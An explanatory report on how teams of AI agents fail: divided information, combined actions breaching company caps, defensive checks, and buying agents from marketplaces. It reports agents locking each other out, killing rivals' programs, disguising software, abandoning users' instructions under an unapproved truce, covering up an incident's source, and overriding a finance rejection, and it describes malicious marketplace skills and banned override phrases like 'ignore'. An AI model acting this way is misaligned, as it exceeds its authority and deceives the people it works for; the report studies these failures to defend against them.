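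Anthropic tested how groups of four agents handle divided information. The agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts known to all four agents supported the wrong option, while each decisive fact for the right one was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right in about 85% of 400 runs, but groups on other models were right 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. With each model, a single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' errors must have come from dividing the facts among agents.

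The clinic experiment supports the same conclusion. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 96.8% of the time as a single agent and 92.8% as a team. When the facts came in over several calls, the single agent still succeeded 92.6% of the time, but the team's rate fell to 56.9%. Sharing the facts isn't always enough, though. When the facts came in over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, the agent handling the case had all the facts by its last action in 57% of cases.

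Better models may reduce the problems caused by dividing information between agents, but not eliminate them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found that all six models it tested lost something at handoffs, and that the loss depended on the limits of each model's ability. A stronger model might hand over today's work correctly but still lose information on the harder jobs people then give it.

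Making agents more suspicious of each other would not solve this, because an agent that dismisses any report that differs from the rest will miss a decisive fact that only one agent knows. But an agent that trusts every report will believe false ones. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose routes based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even when the scout lied often, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

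Agents can also fail to work together because their instructions conflict, even if they communicate perfectly. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave some agents a private memo telling them to cover up the source of a security incident. One agent received proof of which computer the attack had come from but still named a decoy in its report. Using a more capable model might only make the cover-up more convincing. Agents that cooperate well can also harm outsiders, as when trading agents collude on prices.

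Anthropic also gave three agents incompatible instructions without telling them about each other. Each had four hours to rewrite the same program in a different language. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. Some locked other agents' accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down those agents' programs, and some disguised their own software as another agent's.

Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent forcing out the others or with no settlement at all. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although the agents sometimes locked each other out first. The best outcome is usually for the agents to stop and ask a person which language to use. But in several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version performed best, and the losing agents gave up. This ended the conflict,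 but two of the three agents had abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement no user approved.

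## How can agents that each follow their own rules break the organisation's rules?

A team can break a company's rules even when its agents communicate well and none of them exceeds its own authority. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, recorded an example in a simulated customer-service department. Each service agent could pay a customer up to $20 without approval, but company policy set a cap of $40 per customer per quarter. One customer contacted five agents in turn, and all of them paid:

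| Payment | Customer's total | Within the agent's $20 limit? | Within the company's $40 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | Yes | Yes |
| $20 | $35 | Yes | Yes |
| $5 | $40 | Yes | Yes |
| $10 | $50 | Yes | No |
| $15 | $65 | Yes | No |

The customer-service work still gets done in a run like this, so a company that tracks only completed tasks would not notice the extra $25.

### What counts as an interaction failure

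A broken rule doesn't by itself show that teamwork was to blame. Ma and colleagues call something an interaction failure only if it meets four criteria:

1. There is an identifiable point where roles or stages of the work meet, such as a handoff, a review or a series of payments to one customer.
2. What happened there caused the breach, made it worse, authorised it or let it past a check that should have stopped it.
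3. The breach had a real effect, such as money leaving the company.
4. Specific steps in the trace support the first three points.

The second criterion excludes cases where one agent invents a figure and another repeats it unchanged. If the second agent records the figure as verified, the case can count. The third criterion excludes near misses, such as three runs in which a specialist agent gave restricted data to an assistant, but the assistant didn't pass it on to the employee who had asked.

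Ma and colleagues list 13 risks in five families and tested one from each.

| Type of work | Risk they tested | Other risks in the family |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions within local limits | Agents together exceed a shared limit | Two agents keep approving each other's requests; the same agents keep taking a scarce resource |
| Review and sign-off | Reviewers defer to a powerful colleague | An expert's objection disappears from the record |
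| Handoffs and records | A tentative opinion turns into a decision | Evidence goes missing; reports that share one source count as independent |
| Delegation | A specialist reveals data that the requester may not see | Nobody does a required check; an agent makes a decision that belongs to another role |
| Choosing who does the work | A confident agent gets work that needs a better-equipped one | Agents learn to overstate their abilities |

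### Five simulated workflows

Ma and colleagues built one workflow for each tested risk and ran it with ten models. The main experiments had 1,020 runs, and two smaller ones brought the total to 1,158.

| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Several agents' permitted payments together exceeded the cap | 47 of 60 |
| Incident report | Reviewer blamed an innocent vendor after a powerful executive did | 24 of 120 |
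| Discount request | Customer received an email with the wrong approval status | 38 of 150 |
| Data request | Employee received restricted data | 70 of 90 |
| Contract review | Work bypassed the only reviewer with the necessary tool | 149 of 240 |

The agents followed the limits that software enforced, but not every rule that applied to them. The employee handbook set a $40 cap on compensation and banned splitting payments to get round it, but no software enforced either rule. Sharing the payment history was not enough to prevent overpayment. The agent that took the total over the cap had the earlier payments in its context in 33 of 48 runs, but only six such agents had searched the company's policies and only one mentioned the cap.

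The agents also had reasons to pay without checking past payments. A payment of $10 to $15 or more raised the customer's satisfaction score, which was a performance target for some of them. Looking up past payments took six simulated minutes, and the target for a whole case was six to ten minutes. The agents exceeded the cap in 22 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet targets, and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. One of these 48 breaches doesn't count as an interaction failure, because it didn't come from several agents' permitted payments.

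In the incident-report scenario, a payment system had failed for 47 minutes because an internal change had cut its database connections from 200 to 20. One agent wrongly blamed an outside vendor, and a reviewer could consult up to two records before publishing the official cause. The reviewer blamed the vendor in 1.7% of runs when the false claim came from an intern, and in 20.0% when the same claim came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings.

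The reviewers mostly published what they believed. The cause they published contradicted the private opinion they had recorded beforehand in only 3 of 480 runs. But they investigated less with the vice-president than with the intern. With the vice-president, 26 of 120 reviewers opened none of the relevant evidence, compared with 3 of 120 with the intern. Across all conditions, reviewers blamed the vendor in 37 of the 42 runs in which they opened no evidence, and in 2 of the 438 in which they opened some.

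A follow-up with 48 runs varied title and power separately. Power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title of vice-president, compared with engineer, lowered it by 8. The effect of power could still be chance (p = 0.07), but nothing suggests that an impressive title alone increases errors. The simulation also discouraged the reviewer from checking, because opening a restricted record took 20 of the 30 minutes available, was visible to management and, if the reporter had power, counted against the reviewer's career.

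A finance manager said in a meeting that they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount. Only the pricing committee could approve it, and nobody had asked the committee. The first agent's summary dropped the manager's uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases. The next agent had to enter the request in a customer database whose status field had four options, none of which described tentative support from one manager. The decision's status went wrong most often at this step. When the database and the summary differed, the agent that combined them chose the version closer to approval in 41 of 50 cases and never pointed out the conflict.

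Structured handoffs, which Reid and colleagues recommend, can therefore introduce errors if no option fits the facts. Adding four fields didn't help, as 12 of 30 runs ended with a wrong email, compared with 9 of 30 without them. Telling agents to prefer the less definite version when records disagreed reduced the number to 5 of 30, though differences this small could be chance. Across the experiment, later agents caught the error before it reached the customer in 60 runs. But agents sent an email in only 100 of the 150 runs, and more than a third of those emails were wrong.

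**Data request.** An employee asked an assistant a planning question that it could answer only with help from a specialist in human resources, finance or security. The specialist could read the full record, but the assistant didn't tell the specialist which parts the employee was allowed to see. The specialists could ask questions in all 90 runs, but none asked about the employee's permissions. They seem to have relied on a general sense of what is private. The human resources specialists never revealed anyone's pay, but revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs.

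An orchestrator had to assign each contract to one of three reviewers based on how each described its own abilities. Only the legal reviewer could open the company policies needed to spot the most serious problem, a clause about where a supplier may store data. But it realistically estimated that a review would take several days, and the deadline was 12 hours. A general analyst got most of the work and found the problem in 35% of its reviews, compared with 84% for the legal reviewer.

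Overconfident bids explain only part of the misrouting. Giving the orchestrator information about each reviewer's tested abilities reduced the misrouted reviews from 23 of 30 to 16 of 30. Relaxing the deadline in the orchestrator's instructions reduced them to 6 of 30. Most of the mistakes had limited consequences, since the problem got all the way through approval in only 6 of the 240 runs.

### Why changing the model isn't enough

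No model had the lowest failure rate in all five workflows. Llama 3.3 70B was best at protecting restricted data, letting it through in 1 of 9 runs, but it misrouted 21 of 24 contract reviews. GPT-5.5 never blamed the vendor, yet it exceeded the compensation cap in all six runs. Noticing that a colleague might lack permission and questioning a confident bid are different skills, so success at one is a poor predictor of success at the other.

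Each of these rates comes from only 6 to 24 runs, so chance could also change the rankings. Ma and colleagues simulated how similar the rankings would be if the models had the same true order in every workflow. The real rankings agreed less than was typical in the simulation for all ten pairs of workflows, and much less for six of them.

Still, GPT-5.6 Terra came close to being safest overall. It had the lowest or joint lowest rate in three workflows and the second lowest in the discount workflow. Its rate in the data workflow was the third lowest, but it let restricted data through in 6 of 9 runs there. A better model would help this company, but the company would still need to fix the workflow.

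### Two repairs, step by step

Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose a failure in each workflow, change the software and review the change. They then ran each repaired workflow 20 times on new cases. The targeted failure occurred in 3 of the 100 runs, all in the discount workflow.

The repair for compensation moved the cap from the handbook into the payment software:

1. An agent requests a payment.
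2. The software checks that the request has a valid amount and identifies the customer, the quarter and the agent's authority to pay. If anything is missing, it stops.
3. It adds the amount to everything the customer has received that quarter from any agent.
4. It pays only if the new total is no more than $40.

In the opening example, this would have blocked the last two payments. No repaired run exceeded the $40 cap, but some agents bypassed a different control. After the finance agent had rejected a request, another agent paid the customer on its own authority.

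The repair for incident reports made the official cause depend on evidence:

1. The report writer submits a proposed cause and cites the records that support it.
2. The software rejects citations that are out of date, duplicated or from another incident.
3. A separate checker, which doesn't see who made the original claim, tests the proposed cause. It considers the order of events, how the cause would have produced the failure, whether reversing the change helped and whether the evidence rules out other causes.
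4. If the evidence is good enough, the checker issues an authorisation that the writer can use once.

All 20 repaired runs produced a complete report with the right cause. An earlier evidence check had sometimes blocked well-supported reports.

The improvement is hard to measure because all 100 retests used GPT-5.6 Sol. Before the repairs, that model had exceeded the compensation cap in only 2 of 6 runs and was not among the ten models tested in the other four workflows. The related GPT-5.6 Terra never blamed the vendor, even without a repair. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%.

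The contract repair was also tested only on defective contracts. It correctly sent all 20 to a person instead of signing them, but a system that refused to sign anything would have achieved the same score.

### What the failure rates can tell a company

The experiments are evidence that such failures recur across models, and of the conditions that make them more likely, but the rates don't estimate how often the failures happen in real companies. Ma and colleagues designed each workflow so that the failure could occur, and in the data workflow they deliberately left out the controls that would have prevented it. Every incident run used the same outage, and every contract run used the same contract. The models came from seven companies, but not from Anthropic or Google.

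They also provide little evidence that a team does worse than one agent. The only single-agent comparison is a set of 90 contract reviews in which each reviewer worked alone. These reviews measured the reviewers' abilities but did not test whether one agent could handle the whole workflow.

In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a single agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permitted but the user had consented to only a certain amount in total. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the total in 22 of 60 runs, while one running on Gemma-4 never did. Checking whether each action suited the agent's task made almost no difference, as the agent still exceeded the total in 20 of 60 runs. Checking the running total prevented every breach and blocked none of the 120 legitimate runs.

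A lone agent can therefore also break a shared limit if the software checks its actions one at a time. Teams may make this more likely, because five agents that are each allowed to spend $20 can spend $100 between them, but neither study measures how much more likely.

### Checking actions together before they happen

Both studies suggest that software should check the combined effect of agents' actions before carrying them out. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, explains that where to put the check depends on how the breach arises. In the compensation workflow, nothing checked the total, so someone had to add a check. In other cases, a check exists but comes too early. Suppose an insurer refers any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. An agent finds $210,000 and lets the application through,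 and then another document raises the total to $285,000. The insurer needs to repeat the check on the final figure just before it offers a quote.

A check can also fail because other agents give it the wrong count. Suppose a rule requires a senior underwriter to examine any application with three or more problems. One agent finds four problems, but three others each dismiss one as a duplicate or too minor to matter, which they are authorised to do. The final check therefore counts only one problem and doesn't alert the underwriter. To catch this, the check would have to count the problems again from the original documents.

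**Reserving money before spending it.** Even a correct running total can fail to enforce a limit if agents act at the same moment. Suppose a customer may receive at most $40 and has already received $25, and two agents each request another $15. If the software checks both requests before it records either payment, it approves both, and the customer ends up with $55. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a check from a reservation, which sets the amount aside. With reservations, the first request would claim the remaining $15 and the second would fail.

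*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) applies this to computing budgets. Before each call to a model, one ledger for the whole team sets aside the most that the call could use, then releases whatever is left over. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), a monitor adds up usage after each action and halts the agent at the limit. Checking afterwards may be good enough for computing, where a small overrun does little harm, but it would be too late for a payment. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overspending, deals with the risk that an agent in a team could give the same budget to two others. Its solution is to write the software so that a program can't copy a budget or use it after handing it over.

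**Checking combined information.** Pieces of information can add up to a breach, much as payments can. If one agent sends "12" and another sends "34", neither message contains the access code 1234, but an agent that receives both can work it out. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on records split up in this way. Checking each piece separately let through 413 of 480 forbidden actions, while checking the pieces together let through none. Both methods let the agents complete 459 of 480 authorised actions. Counting authorised actions reveals whether a system is just blocking everything, which the retest of the contract repair could not do.

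Zhang and colleagues split up the records so that no single piece would trigger the check. When models wrote their own messages from the assigned pieces, a team reconstructed forbidden information in only 3 of 60 cases. The combined check also works only if it recognises the record. When the researchers divided records among up to 15 agents, the check failed to recognise the record in 19 of 168 cases, even though all the information was there, and those actions were not blocked.

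An agent in one department may not know another department's rules. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a research agent that records a bug fix in a secret project called Titan. A marketing agent that doesn't know the name is secret then mentions the fix in an email to customers. In tests of similar situations, eight models broke company policy between 14% and 98% of the time. A central checker needs access to everything, which a company may not want to give it.

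Wu and Gong propose attaching a label to the information, which stays attached when agents reword it. Before the email goes out, software checks with the research department's system whether customers may see the information and receives only a yes or no. On 200 scenarios they wrote, this method scored 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms. Filtering with instructions to a model scored 0.85. The label helps only if the research department has recorded that Titan is secret.

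In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) also propose simulating each action on a model of the company's data. The software can then allow the action, block it or ask for clarification.

**Negotiating a joint plan.** The checks described so far can block an action, but they don't help agents find an acceptable alternative. Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, designed a system called CAMCO to do this. It looks for a set of actions a₁ to aₙ, one for each agent, that solves

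maximise Σ Uᵢ(aᵢ), subject to Φ(a₁, …, aₙ) = 1 and Σ Rᵢ(aᵢ) ≤ τ

Uᵢ is the value of agent i's action and Rᵢ is its risk. Φ equals 1 if the actions together obey every shared rule, and τ is the maximum total risk the company accepts. Each agent proposes an action, and CAMCO replaces any forbidden proposal with the closest permitted one. If the combined actions still break a shared rule or their total risk exceeds τ, CAMCO raises a penalty λ, and each agent proposes a new action that maximises Uᵢ − λRᵢ.

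For example, suppose an agent can offer a large refund with a value of 10 and a risk of 4, or a small one with a value of 7 and a risk of 2. With no penalty, it chooses the large refund. With λ = 2, the large refund is worth 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 and the small one 7 − 2 × 2 = 3, so it chooses the small one. If the agents haven't found an acceptable combination after a fixed number of rounds, the system switches to a safe state and alerts a person.

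Pasupuleti and colleagues compared CAMCO with other methods in simulations of payment approval, payroll and software deployment. The table gives the range of results across the three.

| Method | Broke a rule | Found no acceptable plan | Value retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents ignore the shared rules | 19–31% | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent limits its own risk | 4–9% | 3–6% | 89–93% |
| Fixed rules block bad actions | 0% | 8–19% | 66–75% |
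| CAMCO | 0% | 1–2% | 92–97% |

CAMCO achieved perfect compliance because it is designed to reject any plan that breaks a coded rule. The more useful finding is that it lost much less value than simple blocking. But a real company would have to assign numbers to the value and risk of every action, and errors in those numbers could make a dangerous plan look acceptable.

Pandey and colleagues prove that any monitor that looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss some breaches. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when someone is free, but not why they are busy. The assistant offers 10 o'clock if the person has an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock if the meeting is a confidential job interview, although the person is free at both times in either case. Each offer looks harmless alone, and only comparing the runs shows that the secret affected the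 choice.

Eight of nine models never objected when they checked such runs one action at a time, but eight of the nine caught the problem every time when they saw both runs together. A company that can't compare runs can prevent this breach by giving the assistant only the free and busy times, so that the reason for a meeting can't influence its offers.

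## Does choosing agents from a marketplace make them more dependable?

A company can add such checks to agents it builds itself. When it buys an agent from a marketplace, another company writes the instructions, chooses the model and often runs the software, so the buyer has to judge the agent from the outside. The marketplace operator could make this much easier by testing agents well and removing the bad ones.

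### How a catalogue works

Salesforce's *What Is AgentExchange?* describes the usual steps for getting an agent from a marketplace. A customer reads descriptions and reviews, tries a read-only demonstration, installs the agent and gives some or all employees access to it. The customer typically pays through the marketplace operator. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025), lets sellers charge for some agents by usage or by contract.

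Google and Microsoft let employees browse agents but leave administrators to decide which ones they can use. According to Google Cloud's *Register and manage marketplace agents*, an employee can request an agent in Gemini Enterprise, but someone has to buy it, connect it and grant access. In the Agent Store that Microsoft opened in May 2025, an administrator can look up an agent's publisher, its last update and the data and tools it uses, then test it alone, assign it to particular groups or block it. However, employees who make an agent with Microsoft's Agent Builder can share it with colleagues without the IT department's approval.

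Where the agent runs affects how much control the buyer has. According to AWS's *AI agent products*, some agents run on the vendor's computers and others in the buyer's cloud account, in a container (a package that holds a program and the software it needs).

### What the operators check

Most of the published checks concern security. Salesforce's *Experience the New AgentExchange* promises technical audits and vulnerability scans for every product, so that customers can "deploy with total confidence". AWS requires containers that run in a buyer's account to be free of critical vulnerabilities. Microsoft says its certification programme audits data handling, security and account management, and includes attempts to break in. An agent could pass all of these checks and still do its job badly, for example by misreading the contracts it receives.

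Checks on the quality of the work are vaguer. Microsoft's certification policies (2024), which now also cover its newer agent products, require agents to respond within nine seconds, pass "Responsible AI checks" and give accurate responses. But the policy on agents sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify how many tasks a reviewer should try.

Google makes the strongest claim. In *Enabling the agentic enterprise*, Google vice-president Thomas (2026) says that every featured agent has passed a four-step evaluation of its basic functionality, output accuracy, autonomous execution and compliance with enterprise standards. Thomas gives no pass mark, and the claim covers only featured agents, not the whole catalogue. Buyers can also filter Google Cloud's listings for agents validated for A2A, a protocol for messages between agents. The filter helps buyers find compatible agents, but a compatible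 agent can still give wrong answers.

### What the contracts say

Marketplace operators promise much less in their contracts than in their marketing. In its customer terms, Google Cloud states that it makes no representations about the performance, functionality or security of vendors' products, or even about the accuracy of their listings. It generally limits its total liability to the greater of $25,000 and the customer's fees for vendors' products over the last 12 months, and excludes liability for lost profits.

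Amazon takes a similar approach. AWS is not a party to the agreement between buyer and seller, and its seller terms make the seller "solely responsible" for the product. AWS may test a product or remove it at any time, but the terms don't require AWS to test how well an agent works. Microsoft tells publishers that they are responsible for building controls into an agent and that the customer is responsible for configuring and operating it.

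Under these terms, which are normal for software, a buyer who relies on a badge has little claim on the operator if the agent proves unreliable. The operators' checks may still be useful.

### The case for catalogues

Specialisation is probably the best argument that marketplace agents are more dependable. Thomas says companies need tools made for particular roles, and some of the agents in Google's catalogue can use information that a general agent lacks. S&P Global's agent, for example, retrieves figures from the company's own financial datasets, and Dun & Bradstreet's agent checks businesses against its own records. Better information can help even if the model is no better than the one the buyer already uses.

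Catalogues also spread the cost of vetting. If 200 companies would each spend £5,000 on a security review of the same agent, one shared review could save them nearly £1 million. AWS offers a standard contract, which a buyer can read once and use for many products. But if the shared review misses a flaw, all 200 companies may miss it.

Competition and easy replacement should put pressure on bad suppliers. Forrester's *Salesforce’s New AgentExchange Store* describes buying and activating an agent in one click, though only within what the research firm calls Salesforce's "walled garden". Leaving can be slower, because the buyer has to reconnect its data, retrain staff and test the replacement. A Google customer may stop using a subscription product at any time but normally still owes the fees for the rest of the term.

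### When buyers can't see quality

Competition improves quality only if buyers can recognise it. The economist George Akerlof explained the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, whose sellers know more about their condition than buyers do. The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose half of the contract-reading agents in a catalogue are careful and half are careless:

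| Agent | Monthly value to a buyer | Monthly cost to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | £1,000 | £800 |
| Careless | £400 | £200 |

A buyer who can't tell careful agents from careless ones will pay at most the average value, £700. That doesn't cover the cost of a careful agent, so the careful suppliers leave. Buyers then learn to expect careless agents and pay no more than £400. Nobody sells careful agents any more, even though buyers would have gained from them at any price between £800 and £1,000.

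Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, brand names and licensing. An operator's badge works somewhat like a licence, and well-known suppliers have reputations to protect. Guarantees would be more convincing, because a supplier of unreliable agents would lose money on them, but the operators' terms leave any guarantee to the supplier. A detailed listing is weak evidence of dependability because it takes little effort to write. Sellers on AWS can now have AI help write their listings, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS adds AI-assisted product listing service to its Marketplace portfolio* (2026).

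Buyers of agents have one advantage over buyers of used cars: they can often pay by usage and stop when they are dissatisfied. This works well for mistakes they notice, such as code that doesn't run. But if an agent overlooks a contract clause that caps price rises, the buyer may overpay for years and still rate the agent highly.

Suppliers may not know how well their agents will handle a buyer's documents either. Unlike a used-car dealer, who can inspect the car, they have usually never seen those documents, so honest disclosure would solve only part of the problem.

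### Why the winner disappoints

The obvious response is to test the agents and buy the best one. Suppose a catalogue lists 50 agents that all truly succeed 70% of the time, and a buyer tries each on 20 tasks. The chance that a particular agent gets at least 18 right is

C(20,18) × 0.7¹⁸ × 0.3² + C(20,19) × 0.7¹⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7²⁰ ≈ 3.5%

Here C(20,18) is the number of ways to choose 18 tasks from 20. With 50 agents, the chance that at least one scores 90% or more is 1 − (1 − 0.035)⁵⁰, or about 84%. The top score averages 91%. The lowest-scoring agent will usually get 50% or less, although it is exactly as good as the top scorer.

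The buyer picks the winner and expects it to fail on one task in ten, but it fails on three in ten. The winner's score on those 20 tasks was due to luck, not cheating, and there is no reason to expect the same luck on new tasks.

Real agents differ, so a high score does carry some information. A standard statistical estimate of an agent's true success rate is

m + s² / (s² + e²) × (score − m)

where m is the average true rate in the catalogue, s is the typical spread of the true rates and e is the typical error of the test. If m is 70%, s is 5 percentage points and e is 10, which is about right for 20 tasks, an agent that scores 90% probably succeeds about 74% of the time. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, but the gain is 4 points and not 20.

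Longer tests reduce the problem. If all 50 agents truly succeed 70% of the time, the top score averages about 80% when each agent does 100 tasks and 75% when each does 500. An organisation can get a similar result with fewer attempts by using the first 20 tasks to make a shortlist, then testing the best five agents on 100 new tasks. The top score in the second test will average about 75%. This takes 1,500 attempts in total, compared with 5,000 for testing every agent on 100 tasks. The second test must use new tasks because the shortlisted agents did unusually well on the old ones.

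User ratings have the same statistical problem, and others. Customers give agents different work, and those who give up on an agent early may never rate it. Suppliers' self-reported scores are even harder to interpret, because a supplier can run several tests and publish the best result.

### A good agent in the wrong workflow

Even an accurate score applies only to the kind of work in the test. Suppose an agent correctly reads 95% of a supplier's sample contracts, which are clean English documents. The firm with 400 supplier contracts has 300 like that, but the other 100 are poor scans with amendments in separate files, and the agent reads only 60% of them correctly. It therefore reads about 86% of the firm's contracts correctly. Reid and colleagues add that language models are sensitive to small changes in how a request is worded, so results could differ even on identical documents if the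 firm's staff word their questions differently from those in the test.

The agent also has to work with the steps before and after it. If each of a workflow's four steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole workflow succeeds about 81% of the time. Replacing one step with a catalogue agent that succeeds 99% of the time raises this to about 85%. But if, in 5% of cases, the new agent's output omits something the next step needs, the success rate falls back to about 81%, which cancels the gain.

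Suppliers seem to recognise the problem. Reid and colleagues note that specialist suppliers often send engineers to work inside the customer's organisation and adapt the agent to its systems. This may make the agent considerably more reliable, but the scores and ratings in the catalogue don't describe the adapted version.

A buyer can learn more by testing the agent on work the buyer has already finished. The firm could give the agent 100 contracts that its lawyers have already checked, including the scans, and carry the output through to the final step. A read-only demonstration can't replace this test because it uses the supplier's material.

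### Changes after the purchase

A buyer's evaluation applies only to the version tested. In guidance for publishers, Microsoft warns that changes to an agent's prompts, model or guardrails can alter its results, often immediately and for many customers at once. These changes can happen without any edit to the program's ordinary code, and the buyer may see nothing different on the screen.

The operators' rules on updates leave considerable room for this. Under its vendor agreement, Google Cloud reviews a product before listing it. If a change means the product no longer meets the listing requirements or makes its supporting documents untrue, the vendor must submit it for another review within 30 days of the change. If Google finds that a product breaks the requirements, the vendor has another 60 days to fix it before Google may reduce the vendor's share of the revenue. A new model that makes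 an agent less accurate might not trigger any of these steps.

Buyers have better protection against changes in price and legal terms. Google customers keep their price for the current subscription term. On AWS, a customer who pays by usage for a publicly listed product keeps the old licence until they cancel and subscribe again. These rules don't stop the supplier from replacing the model the day after the purchase.

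Buyers have more control when they run the agent in their own account, because they can keep an old container. But if the program in the container calls a model that another company hosts, that model can still change. In Google's catalogue, partners host the agents in their own cloud projects, according to IT Brief UK, so the buyer may not have a copy to keep.

Regular retesting can catch a decline, but a small test often misses it. If an update lowers an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%, the agent still has about a 21% chance of scoring 90% or more on 20 tasks. The overall score can also hide a change in which tasks fail. An agent that used to misread one contract in ten at random might now misread every contract in French and still get the same score. The buyer should keep a fixed set of tasks and compare results task by task, and also try new tasks that the supplier can't have prepared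 for.

### Harmful listings

The best-known cases of harmful listings in 2026 came from ClawHub, a public registry with little vetting where almost anyone could publish "skills" for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Skills are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that users can add to extend the agent. In February, the security company Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined, or about 12%, were malicious. Many posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers, and included instructions for users to install extra software that stole passwords and other data.

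OpenClaw's developers responded by letting users report skills, hiding those with several reports and scanning uploads with the malware-detection service VirusTotal. Reports help only after somebody has noticed the harm, and the developers acknowledged that the scans would not catch everything. A scanner can recognise a known malicious program, but a skill can also do harm through written instructions, such as telling the agent to send a file to the wrong place.

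The 12% is a share of listings, not of downloads, and it is weak evidence about business catalogues that review products before listing them. But those catalogues have a similar problem when an agent chooses which other agent to use, because the descriptions it reads can contain instructions as well as exaggerated claims of ability. Microsoft's policies therefore ban phrases such as "ignore" and "new instructions", as well as hidden characters, from an agent's manifest, the file that describes it to the system. This blocks crude attempts at manipulation, but not false claims written in normal business language.

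### What to ask a supplier

Since the operators leave most of the responsibility with suppliers, a buyer needs answers from the supplier before it connects an agent to real work:

- **Which model does the agent use, and who can change it?** The buyer should ask for notice of changes, time to test the new version and the option of keeping the old one for a while.
- **What did the supplier test?** A success rate means little without the type and number of tasks, the number of attempts at each task and the version. Microsoft advises publishers to set accuracy targets and repeat their tests after every change to a model or prompt, so a careful publisher should have these results.
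- **Where does the data go?** Once Google has shared a customer's data with a vendor, it has no further control over that data, and the vendor's own terms apply.
- **What can the agent do?** AWS requires sellers to document the permissions that a product needs in the buyer's account and to keep them to a minimum. The buyer should compare them with the job it wants done, since an agent that only reads contracts doesn't need permission to delete them.
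- **Who will report a security problem?** Google's vendor agreement requires vendors to tell Google about incidents and critical vulnerabilities. A buyer who wants to hear directly should put that in its own contract.
- **What happens at the end?** The buyer may need its records, a period of continued service and a way to withdraw the agent's access. AWS generally requires sellers to support existing customers for at least 90 days after removing a product.

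The contract should also state the supplier's liability for mistakes. A small company may find it hard to negotiate any of these terms. If the supplier refuses, the company's main protection is to give the agent less access and assign it work that is easy to check.

### Many suppliers, one model

Another reason for the buyer to ask about the model is that ten suppliers can offer ten agents with different names and prices that all run on the same one. Their errors are then likely to be correlated, so hiring one to check another gives less protection than a buyer might expect from two brands. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents share one specification, a single flaw can appear in all of them, and a shared model can have a similar effect across suppliers.

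Sharing a model also makes the catalogue's rankings less informative. If 50 agents have similar true success rates because they run on the same model, their order is mostly due to luck. For an agent that scored 90%, reducing the typical spread in true success rates (s in the earlier formula) from 5 points to 2 lowers the estimate of its true rate from 74% to about 71%.

A backup supplier may not help during an outage either. Suppose two agents are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. If half of each agent's downtime comes from outages at a model service they share, both are down for at least about 44 hours a year. So a company that wants a real backup has to find out which model and whose computers each supplier depends on.

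## What happens when agents buy, sell and bargain with one another?

In an agent-to-agent market, a firm's results depend on other companies' agents as well as its own.

The argument for such markets is that comparing offers takes people a lot of time. Suppose hauliers' prices for a delivery range evenly from £900 to £1,100. The lowest of n quotes then averages

900 + 200 / (n + 1)

If a single quote for a job averages £1,000, the lowest of three might average £950 and the lowest of 20 about £910. If each quote takes an employee half an hour, getting 20 instead of three means more than a day's extra work to save about £40. An agent might collect all 20 in minutes. Agents can also ask about details that aren't in any listing. In an example from *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), a marketplace uses earlier customers' feedback to suggest caterers for an event, and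 the agents then talk to one another to check whether each caterer suits the event.

The firm saves this money only if its agent waits for the quotes and compares them, and if the hauliers' agents compete on price. Experiments give reasons to doubt both conditions.

### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, simulated a market in which every customer and business had an agent. The customers wanted Mexican food or a contractor. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

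A customer might ask their agent for a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches listings of business names and descriptions, then messages businesses to ask about prices and amenities. A business's agent can reply or propose an order with items and prices. The customer's agent completes the deal by paying for one of the proposals.

The researchers scored each deal by the customer's gain:

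U = V × F − P

V is the value of getting everything in the request, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the deal meets the whole request and 0 otherwise, and P is the price paid. If the flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 gains $12 if the restaurant has everything requested, but loses $10 if there is no live music. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all completed deals.

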